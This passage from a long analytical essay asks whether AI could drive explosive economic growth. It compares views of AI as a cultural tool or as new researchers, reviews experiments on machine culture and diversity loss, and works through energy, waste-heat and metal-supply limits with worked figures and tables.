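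80,000 Hours describes a line of test scores that became about twice as steep around October 2025. That doubling is also not yet a self-sustaining acceleration. If the feedback were strong enough to sustain itself, the line should keep getting steeper. A single bend could equally be a temporary spurt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That is some evidence against a spurt, but one year is a short time for limits to show. Cotra's suggestion that superintelligence could arrive within a year, which she calls a naive extrapolation, depends on the acceleration compounding.

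Faster progress at one company could also leave the world economy largely unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve on tasks that computers can check, from broad capabilities, which raise output. Narrow capabilities could accelerate for some time before broad ones did. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

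## Whether AI adds new innovators or spreads existing knowledge

The growth argument counts a working AI system as an extra researcher, so a thousand copies of a program that do the work of a thousand scientists add a thousand members to the collective brain. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) disagree with this way of counting in their *Science* article, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which help people use what other people know. A library, for example, may make its readers more inventive without adding to the number of inventors.

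### Models as a cultural technology

A baker can use the market price of flour without knowing about the harvest or the freight charges behind it. The price is useful partly because it leaves out nearly everything. According to Farrell and colleagues, a large model compresses human writing and images in a similar way, and can also rearrange them. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application deals indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

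In their view, such a system lacks the abilities that make people innovators. People act on the world, revise their beliefs when evidence contradicts them and set new goals, whereas a language model estimates which words are likely to come next. It should therefore do best where it has plenty of training text and worst in new situations, where scientists make discoveries. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could one day do what brains do, but in 2025 they thought all existing systems were very far from it.

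### Models as new minds

James Evans, a co-author of that article, has since co-written a paper supporting the other view. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new ways of joining minds, while individual brains stayed much the same. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, so the system was more capable than he was. AI agents could extend this sequence, because an agent can copy itself, give the copies separate tasks and combine their results. The three expect billions of people to work with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of agents.

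They also report that models rewarded only for correct answers began to reason like a group of people questioning and checking one another, without being trained to. When the researchers encouraged this, accuracy on hard problems improved. This is good evidence against the claim that models only reproduce likely sequences of words, since the reward depends on whether the answer is right. It is weaker evidence that many agents would invent more than one could. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a friendly but sceptical reply, finds it hollow to argue that AI agents must become collectively intelligent because people have. The argument also requires that the agents differ enough to learn from each other.

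The same AI program can both spread existing knowledge and act as a new innovator. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes the same model as both an instrument for studying a culture and a new actor that changes it. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) likewise calls language models both products of cultural evolution and new agents within it.

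### What each view predicts for growth

Suppose new ideas arrive in proportion to research effort, R. If AI is a tool that multiplies the work of H human researchers by m, then

R = m × H

If AI systems are researchers in their own right, and N of them each do as much as a person, then

R = H + N

In a country with 1 million researchers, a tool that triples their productivity raises R, the effective number of researchers, to 3 million. R then stays there until the tool improves or more people take up research. Adding 2 million AI researchers also raises R to 3 million. But if the economy then doubles in size and buys twice as many AI researchers, R reaches 5 million, and the extra ideas help the economy grow further and fund still more of them.

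Writing and print fit the first equation. They let each person learn from many more people, but the number of inventors still depended on births and schooling. Their effects were still large. Farrell and colleagues credit faster printing with an important part in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution, and say that formal science depended on new institutions such as journals and rapid mail. The technology view therefore allows for a big rise in growth, but unlike the view that AI adds new innovators, it predicts that the rise will level off unless people supply more effort or keep finding better tools.

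The two equations are equivalent if m rises whenever the economy spends more on computers. A tool that kept improving in this way, with a fixed number of human supervisors, would accelerate growth as much as new researchers would. Growth therefore depends less on whether AI has a mind than on whether human labor still limits research.

### Machine culture

In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) define the term as culture that machines generate or mediate. They argue that AI affects all the main processes of cultural evolution, because it can produce new variants, pass them on and select among them.

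Their best example of a new variant comes from the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that it estimated a human would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, rediscovered strategies people already knew and found better ones. Professional players' decisions hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, then improved suddenly after AlphaGo appeared. Some of the players' new moves resembled neither earlier human play nor AlphaGo's, so people had built on its discoveries as well as copying them. A program similar to AlphaGo Zero rated the quality of these decisions. Its ratings might favour players who had learned to play like it, but such programs are also much stronger than any human judge.

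Chatbots pass on culture when they teach, and people have used them to help revive dying languages, although models perform poorly in languages with little training text. Recommendation systems select culture when they determine which songs or news stories reach people. In 2023, Brinkmann and colleagues contrasted AlphaGo with language models, which mainly reproduced what people had written. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes generative systems as having begun to operate as independent sources of innovation. But different systems do the teaching, selecting and innovating, and cumulative culture requires these processes to work together, so that somebody learns a new variant, improves it and passes it on again.

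### Producing something new

AlphaGo Zero clearly produced something new, but in a game with fixed rules and a definite winner. The evidence from research is more mixed. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and the figures rest on ratings made by Anthropic's own models. A constant bias in those ratings would not explain so large a rise, but it could make the 26 percent figure too high or too low.

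Outside judges were harsher in Kirgis and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on unpublished research questions in machine learning and did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, using an OpenAI model, had a similar outcome. Two cases are a very small sample, and researchers may judge rival answers to their own questions harshly. Still, the study suggests that agents can carry out experiments before they can reliably judge what the experiments show.

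Mathematical results can be checked more strictly. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step is valid, and OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. Checking a proof this way doesn't show whether other mathematicians will find the theorem useful.

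On the collective-brain theory, most human inventions are combinations of existing ideas. Guilbeault and colleagues point out that Newton and Leibniz both invented the calculus, and that Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed telephone patents on the same day in 1876. Such coincidences suggest that the ideas in circulation strongly constrain what even very original people discover. Defenders of the technology view can say that a model with a new proof has only recombined known methods, but by that standard most human inventors would not be innovators either.

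### Passing discoveries on

People can learn a machine's discovery and keep it after the machine is removed. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) asked 1,155 people to choose ten moves through a network of links that added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach links worth 400 points each. People rarely thought of doing this, but a learning algorithm found the strategy within minutes.

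The experimenters created 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the first-generation players were machines. Later players saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether that player was a machine. Nine of the 15 populations with machines kept the best strategy to the end, three generations after anyone had last seen a machine play. The other six learned it but later lost it. In the populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered it.

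In this experiment, the machines innovated, and people preserved and passed on what they found. But the experimenters designed a task in which the best strategy was hard to find, easy to learn and visibly better. In their simulation, machines made no such difference when learners copied someone at random. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* describes an earlier experiment in which people could imitate an AI's unintuitive solution, but later learners did not adopt it. Other discoveries may be impossible for people to learn. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well, but it has not given biologists a new intuition that they could teach.

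AI systems can also learn from one another. In *GlossoGen* (2026), strong models invented languages and passed some of them to new agents, including weaker models that could not have invented a language alone. The paper concludes that current models have the ingredients of cumulative culture. "Ingredients" is a fair description, because cumulative culture requires more than passing on an invention. The languages would also have to improve over many generations.

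### Improving over successive rounds

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested whether AI agents can build on one another's partial knowledge. He created 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. In one, an agent has to discover that lamps show how to set two dials before it presses a button. A single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In the comparison, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. The rules of every world could fit within that limit.

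All six models learned less in the chain than a single agent did. After eight rounds, the chain had reached the level a single agent reached after about four, and between 19 and 48 percent of what a model gained from experience was lost. Each agent wrote its note from the previous note and one round of play, so a rule that took several rounds to work out was easily lost. When agents could consult the full record of earlier rounds, they recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss with notes of the same length, in the worlds where the loss was greatest.

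This loss is an example of Tomasello's ratchet slipping. Liu found that giving the writers better instructions barely reduced it, but giving every new agent the complete record eliminated it. People cannot hand over their experience in this way, so AI systems could accumulate knowledge more reliably than people do, at least while the record is short enough for a new agent to read.

Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, built a fuller version of the ratchet. Four small language models each proposed solutions to mathematical problems, and a solution was kept only if all the other models approved it. The best of these went into a shared memory, and the models trained on them before the next round. Scores rose steadily, and each model's average across four tests ended 8.8 to 18.9 points higher than it began. Zhuang then removed parts of the system one at a time.

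| Version | Average score of the four models |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 41.5 |
| Full system | 54.8 |
| Without the shared memory | 49.6 |
| Without training on the solutions | 45.5 |
| Without checking by other models | 37.8 |

Without the checks, the models learned from each other's mistakes and ended up worse than they started. The system met the core criteria for cumulative culture when the checks were in place, but the tests used problems that people had already solved, and the small models were still catching up with larger ones. The result shows that AI systems can improve by learning from each other, but not whether they can go beyond what people know this way.

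### Choosing without people

A population of AI systems also needs some way to tell good variants from bad ones. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied agents that had left messages for one another on public wikis. The agents remembered nothing from earlier runs, so they could pass information on only through the pages. An agent's chance of using a word or spelling was close to that form's share of what was already on the page. Usernames spread in the same way. A simple model reproduced this pattern well without taking quality into account. In the model, newcomers copied 93 percent of the pieces of their names and invented the rest. Similar models describe fashions in baby names.

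These agents had a culture in the sense that they learned from one another, but nothing here shows that the culture improved. Names and spellings are a lenient test because one is usually as good as another, so the agents might have been more selective about useful information.

Where AI systems have improved through selection, people set the standard. AlphaGo Zero chose its own moves, but people had defined winning. Zhuang's models checked one another's answers in a subject where answers are either right or wrong. In the experiment with networks, people chose whom to copy by looking at scores. AI therefore comes closest to meeting every criterion in games, mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the results. In most science, someone still has to decide whether a result is true and worth building on, and the rejected papers suggest that AI systems were not yet good at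 this in 2026.

### Loss of diversity

A collective brain needs members who have different ideas, and AI systems may have too few. Suppose there are M equally good ideas to find, and each of N systems picks one at random. The expected number of different ideas is

M × [1 − (1 − 1/M)^N]

The table compares systems that all draw on the same 1,000 ideas with systems split into two equal groups, each drawing on a separate 1,000, perhaps because the groups learned from different material.

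| Number of systems | Ideas found from one shared pool | Ideas found from two pools |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 787 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,987 |

The difference hardly matters for a hundred systems. Ten thousand copies of the same system exhaust the shared pool, so more copies add nothing. Real discoveries open up new questions, so the pool would not stay fixed, but the example shows why a million identical researchers may discover much less than a million different ones.

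Experiments suggest that AI can make creative work less varied. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser in which AI assistance improved individual writers' stories but made the stories more alike. It also describes earlier research in which AI agents at first outperformed people on a creative task, but the agents' work became less varied over time. Farrell and colleagues had already given a reason to expect this loss of variety, which is that models reproduce common patterns more accurately than rare ones.

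The loss could compound if new models train on the output of old ones. Brinkmann and colleagues explain that models tend to overproduce whatever is already common, and that repeated training amplifies this bias until very few variants remain, a process researchers call model collapse. For example, if 10 percent of essays take a minority view and each round of training raises the odds of the majority view by half, only about 0.2 percent would take the minority view after ten rounds.

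Collapse is not inevitable. Brinkmann and colleagues think human contributions may prevent it, because people have other habits that work against uniformity. Zhuang's models improved over many rounds of training on their own group's output, because checking removed most of the errors, so training on machine output need not make models worse. His mixed group improved faster and further than groups of similar models. But Zhuang measured accuracy, and a group can become more accurate while its members grow more alike. Farrell and colleagues suggest having models with different perspectives debate one another, which would help only if companies had a reason to keep the models different.

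People converge too. In experiments by Guilbeault and colleagues, large groups working separately invented very similar categories for unfamiliar things. But human groups also have different languages, schools and surroundings, while many AI systems are copies of a few models. Letting systems learn from trial and error instead of human text, as AlphaGo Zero did, could be one way around the problem, but it works only where they can easily try things and see what happens.

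### Results that would decide between the views

A laboratory could test which of the two equations for research effort holds by keeping its human staff constant, running two, four and eight times as many AI systems, and counting the results that outside experts accept. If the number of accepted results keeps rising roughly in line with the number of systems, human staff no longer limit research, and the systems behave like new researchers. If it levels off because staff have no time to direct and check the work, the systems behave like tools. Anthropic's index cannot settle this because it measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how many useful results the work produces.

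A version of Liu's experiment with unsolved problems would test for cumulative culture more directly. A chain of AI systems would choose which findings to keep, and experts would judge only the final results. Researchers would compare the chain with one system that used the same total computing power. If the chain's lead kept growing over many rounds, it would be hard to deny that the systems had a cumulative culture of their own.

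Guilbeault and colleagues also discuss models trained only on texts written before a certain date. If a model trained on nothing later than 1900 could propose and test discoveries from the following decades, it would be doing more than spreading existing knowledge. Failure would be less informative, because so little text survives from before 1900 that the model might be too weak.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes that AI would break with earlier technologies if systems materially improved their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight. The research that Claude led at Anthropic does not meet this standard, because people still supervised it. But AI could speed up research enough to transform growth even with a few people in charge, so this test is a better measure of AI's independence than of its economic importance.

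## How far energy supply would limit growth driven by AI

If White was right that energy drives history, a new era should begin with a new source of energy. Farmers captured sunlight through crops, and industry released the sunlight stored in coal. AI has so far only consumed energy. It could still open a new era by getting far more output from the energy people already have, or by helping them build a much larger supply, for instance from fusion or from cheap solar panels that robots make and install.

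### How much electricity AI uses

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5 percent of the world total, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts the figure for 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours and projects 950 in 2030, about 3 percent of the world total. These figures include email, websites and other ordinary computing. Data centres built for AI used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than the year before, and the IEA expects their electricity use to triple by 2030.

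Data centres still use a small share of the world's energy. Their 485 terawatt-hours a year averages 55 gigawatts, while people use about 20,000 gigawatts of energy in all forms. World electricity demand grew by 3 percent in 2025, according to IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, and data centres contributed only about a quarter of a percentage point. Forecasts of computing's electricity use also have a poor record. McKibben's *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?* cites the energy analyst Amory Lovins, who notes that the American coal industry claimed in 1999 that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020, which proved far too high.

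Individual sites are nevertheless large enough to strain local grids. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. Running at full power all year, it would use 8.3 terawatt-hours. A company can have a data centre running in two to three years, but IEA's *Energy demand from AI* notes that power stations and transmission lines take longer. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts, more than the national peak demand of 45 gigawatts, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Developers will probably not build all of them.

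Some American data centre developers plan to avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning natural gas on site, so AI is for now increasing demand for a fossil fuel. According to the IEA's satellite tracking, about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building. On-site power may not be faster than waiting for the grid, because a reliable plant needs 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data centre's demand, and orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025.

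### More output from the same energy

The IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. AI's total energy consumption still rose, because more people used AI and some new uses, such as video generation and agents, take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) treats such rebound effects as a reason AI cannot cause explosive growth. But in a rebound, people get more output from AI as well as using more energy, so it is a stronger argument against expecting energy savings than against expecting growth.

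The energy efficiency of the world economy has improved far more slowly. The physicist Thomas Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, finds that energy use per dollar of output has fallen by 1.1 percent a year. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) finds that the inverse, output per unit of energy, rose by 1.2 percent a year between 1965 and 2020. At that pace, an economy with a fixed energy supply could grow by only 1.2 percent a year. To grow by 30 percent a year, it would have to cut energy use per unit of output by 23 percent every year (1 − 1/1.3 ≈ 0.23).

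More efficient machines could not deliver that for long. Vinding (2021), in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, notes that electric motors are already about 90 percent efficient, so they cannot become several times more efficient. Murphy adds that LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* estimates that people waste about two-thirds of the energy they use. Eliminating all of that waste would triple the useful energy, enough for about four years of 30 percent growth.

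The economy can also change what it produces. Abbot and Malani give the example of television, which lets one basketball court entertain millions of people instead of a few thousand. Murphy doubts that such changes can continue indefinitely. Suppose half the economy depends on physical resources whose supply has stopped growing, and total output rises tenfold. The physical part would then be 5 percent of the economy, and 0.5 percent after another tenfold rise. Food and energy would be almost free even though everyone needs them and nobody could produce more, so one rich person could buy the entire supply and raise the price.

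This is a good argument against endless growth on a fixed supply. It is weaker against one or two tenfold rises in output, because the share of income that people in rich countries spend on food has already fallen a long way without anyone cornering the market, though food supplies were growing at the time. At 30 percent annual growth, each tenfold rise would take less than nine years.

The IEA considers much milder growth and expects AI's effect on the economy to raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 percent in 2035. The increase is small partly because the economic gains would be concentrated in services that use little energy. The IEA also identifies uses of AI that could save about 3 percent of the energy used by consumers and businesses. AI could therefore speed up ordinary growth somewhat without a new source of energy, but explosive growth would soon require one.

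### What a hundredfold rise in output would require

An economy growing by 30 percent a year becomes a hundred times larger in ln 100 ÷ ln 1.3 ≈ 17.6 years. Estimates of present energy use range from Murphy's 18 terawatts to the 23 in *Macroeconomic dynamics*. If energy per unit of output stayed the same, use would rise from a round figure of 20 terawatts to 2,000.

Nearly all of this energy would end up as heat. The Earth has a surface of 510 million million square metres, so the heat would average 2,000 ÷ 510, or 3.9 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has about the same effect on the planet's energy balance. For comparison, sunlight delivers 1,360 watts per square metre at the top of the atmosphere, and the Earth reflects 29.3 percent of it. Multiplying the rest by the area of the disc that the Earth presents to the Sun gives

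1,360 × (1 − 0.293) × πR² ≈ 122,600 terawatts

where R is the Earth's radius. Energy use of 2,000 terawatts would be 1.6 percent of this. Murphy's temperature equation, which omits feedbacks such as extra water vapour, gives a warming of about 1°C. Climate scientists put the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide at about 3°C with feedbacks included.

The next table repeats the calculation with energy per unit of output falling at Murphy's historical rate and about nine times as fast.

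| Energy per unit of output | Energy use when output is 100 times larger | Waste heat | Years until use reaches 2,000 TW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2,000 TW | 3.9 W/m² | 17.6 |
| Falls 1.1% a year | 1,650 TW | 3.2 W/m² | 18.3 |
| Falls 10% a year | 310 TW | 0.6 W/m² | 29.3 |

Efficiency gains at the historical rate would delay the problem by less than a year. If energy per unit of output fell by 10 percent a year, the difference would be substantial, but it would have to drop to less than a sixth of its starting level in under two decades. Eliminating all waste would only cut it to a third, so a shift towards less physical goods would have to more than halve it again.

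Fusion would not solve the heat problem, because it turns energy that would otherwise have stayed in its fuel into heat. Most of the sunlight that solar panels absorb would have warmed the ground anyway, so they add heat only where they are darker than the surface they cover. On pale desert sand, however, the extra sunlight they absorb can equal the electricity they produce.

Writers usually present these limits as distant because energy use has grown slowly. The table below compares growth from 20 terawatts at Murphy's rate of 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold per century, with growth at 30 percent a year.

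| Limit | Energy use | Years at 2.3% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat comparable to doubled carbon dioxide | 2,000 TW | 200 | 18 |
| Heat equal to 10% more sunlight | 12,300 TW | 280 | 24 |
| All the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 122,600 TW | 380 | 33 |
| The Sun's entire output | 380 million million TW | 1,330 | 117 |

The second row is the lowest level at which climate models in Abbot and Malani's paper produce a runaway greenhouse effect, which would make the planet uninhabitable. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, a 2026 conference abstract, makes the same point about timing and suggests that AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3 to 15 percent a year. Its arithmetic is sound, but data centres now contribute a quarter of a percentage point to that growth, which gives little support to the 15 percent figure.

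Abbot and Malani also note that people could avoid the heat limit by moving power generation or industry into space. This would not help an economy that reached the limit before it could build there.

### The Kardashev scale

Writers who imagine growth beyond these limits often use a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. In its usual modern form, a Type I civilisation uses about as much energy as reaches its planet from its star, a Type II uses the star's whole output, and a Type III uses the output of a galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan added a formula for the steps in between:

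K = (log₁₀P − 6) ÷ 10

where P is power in watts. Humanity's 20 terawatts, or 2 × 10¹³ watts, gives K = 0.73. The hundredfold rise to 2,000 terawatts would bring it to 0.93. Type I, on Sagan's formula, is 10,000 terawatts, so a civilisation could nearly reach the runaway greenhouse level before it got much past the first type.

Power was the right quantity for Kardashev's purpose, which was to work out what kinds of radio signal astronomers might detect from other civilisations, but it is a poor measure of progress. If everyone on Earth did exactly what they do now with half the energy, K would fall from 0.73 to 0.70, though nobody would be worse off. This is because the scale includes the E in White's formula but not the T. It also doesn't measure health, knowledge or peace, so a civilisation that wasted a star's output would rank above one that used a planet's output to live well.

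Energy use also could not move up the scale at a steady rate. Murphy calculates that if it grew tenfold per century, it would rise from the Sun's output to the Milky Way's in 1,100 years. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so no civilisation could spread fast enough to sustain that growth.

### Whether the supply could grow fast enough

Growth could stall long before it reaches any planetary limit, because people cannot build power stations and mines quickly enough. Nate Hagens, host of the podcast *The Great Simplification*, made this case in February 2026 in response to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which compared powerful AI to a country of 50 million geniuses in a data centre. Hagens objected that such a country would also need copper, water, transmission lines and power, and that AI was already pricing other users out of some of these. He asked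 whether the growth of 10 to 20 percent a year that Amodei foresaw was physically possible. Hagens described this as a doubling every five to ten years, but it would be every four to seven, which slightly strengthens his point.

Smil has long argued that energy transitions take decades. Britain's adoption of steam power supports him, since steam still supplied only a fifth of installed power nearly ninety years after Newcomen's first engine. New fuels need new mines, machines and skills, and owners of old equipment have reason to keep using it. AI and robots might relieve shortages of labour and know-how, but it is unclear how much of the delay those shortages caused.

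In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast an energy system could grow if robots did all the labour. The estimate depends mainly on the energy payback time, which is how long equipment takes to produce the energy used to make it. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. If supply grows at a continuous rate g and the payback time is T, building new equipment uses a share gT of the energy produced. This share cannot exceed 100 percent, so the growth rate cannot exceed 1/T.

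Binder estimates that solar power built with present methods has an energy payback time of 1.6 years, counting the energy used by suppliers. Growth of 30 percent a year is a continuous rate of 0.26, so building new panels would take about 0.26 × 1.6, or roughly 40 percent, of the energy supply, which is a heavy burden but a possible one. He then designs a solar power system with very thin panels that only need to last a year, and finds a payback time of about ten days, including storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission. The same growth would then take less than 1 percent of the supply. After accounting for factories, construction delays and transport, he concludes that the energy system could double in ten days to a month.

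These calculations give upper bounds. The design relies on solar cells that manufacturers do not yet make at scale, and Binder thinks robots and chips, which have long supply chains, could be harder to scale up than solar panels. The person who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, on an effective altruism forum judged that the work shows that such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

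Metals are a more definite obstacle, though Binder argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier in the interview summarised in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*. The table below scales his estimates up proportionally to 2,000 terawatts. Reserves are what mining companies could profitably extract today, while resources also include less certain or less profitable deposits.

| Million tonnes | Needed for 100 TW | Needed for 2,000 TW | Reserves | Resources |
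|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 2,750 | 55,000 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 |
| Copper | 88 | 1,770 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Nickel | 26 | 520 | 140 | at least 350 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 25 | 6 | – |
| Iodine | 9 | 180 | 6.3 | at least 90,000 |

The listed resources seem to contain enough material for a fivefold increase in energy supply, except for iodine, which people could extract from seawater. A hundredfold increase would need more copper than they contain. By Binder's figures, the copper would run out once solar panels covered a little over a quarter of the world's land, though he writes that it would become a problem only after they covered most of it. Manufacturers could replace some copper with aluminium, and higher prices would encourage exploration. If panels lasted only a year, recyclers would have to recover nearly all the metal every year. Hagens is therefore right that materials matter, though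 they seem to leave room for several doublings of energy supply.

Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar conclusion from sunlight and land. They estimate that the Earth has room for about a thousand times present energy use and about a hundred times the present built-up area. They overestimate present energy use and underestimate sunlight, so sunlight alone would allow more growth than they claim, but they do not consider waste heat. They accept that some resource must eventually stop growth, but argue that a hundredfold expansion would still count as explosive growth if automation took 20 years or less. They use the number of bottlenecks in past growth to estimate a 40 percent chance that a new one appears before growth speeds up tenfold. They then lower this estimate, without saying by how much, and conclude that such limits are unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

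Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, also expect physical limits to stop automated production from speeding up, but only eventually. Smaller machines can be built faster, just as bacteria reproduce faster than large animals, so Davidson and Hadshar think designers would keep making machines smaller. This could raise the maximum speed of construction, though it would not change how much heat the Earth can radiate.

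Erdil and Besiroglu cite China as a precedent for rapid building. Its economy grew by about 10 percent a year for long periods and by about 15 percent at its peak. Explosive growth, at 30 percent a year, would be twice that peak rate, which they think AI could make possible. But China was catching up with richer countries and could buy proven equipment from them, while the first economy to grow at 30 percent would have to develop its own. It would also need permission to build. The IEA lists planning systems and local opposition among the causes of delay for data centres today, and cheaper robot labour would do little to shorten disputes over land.
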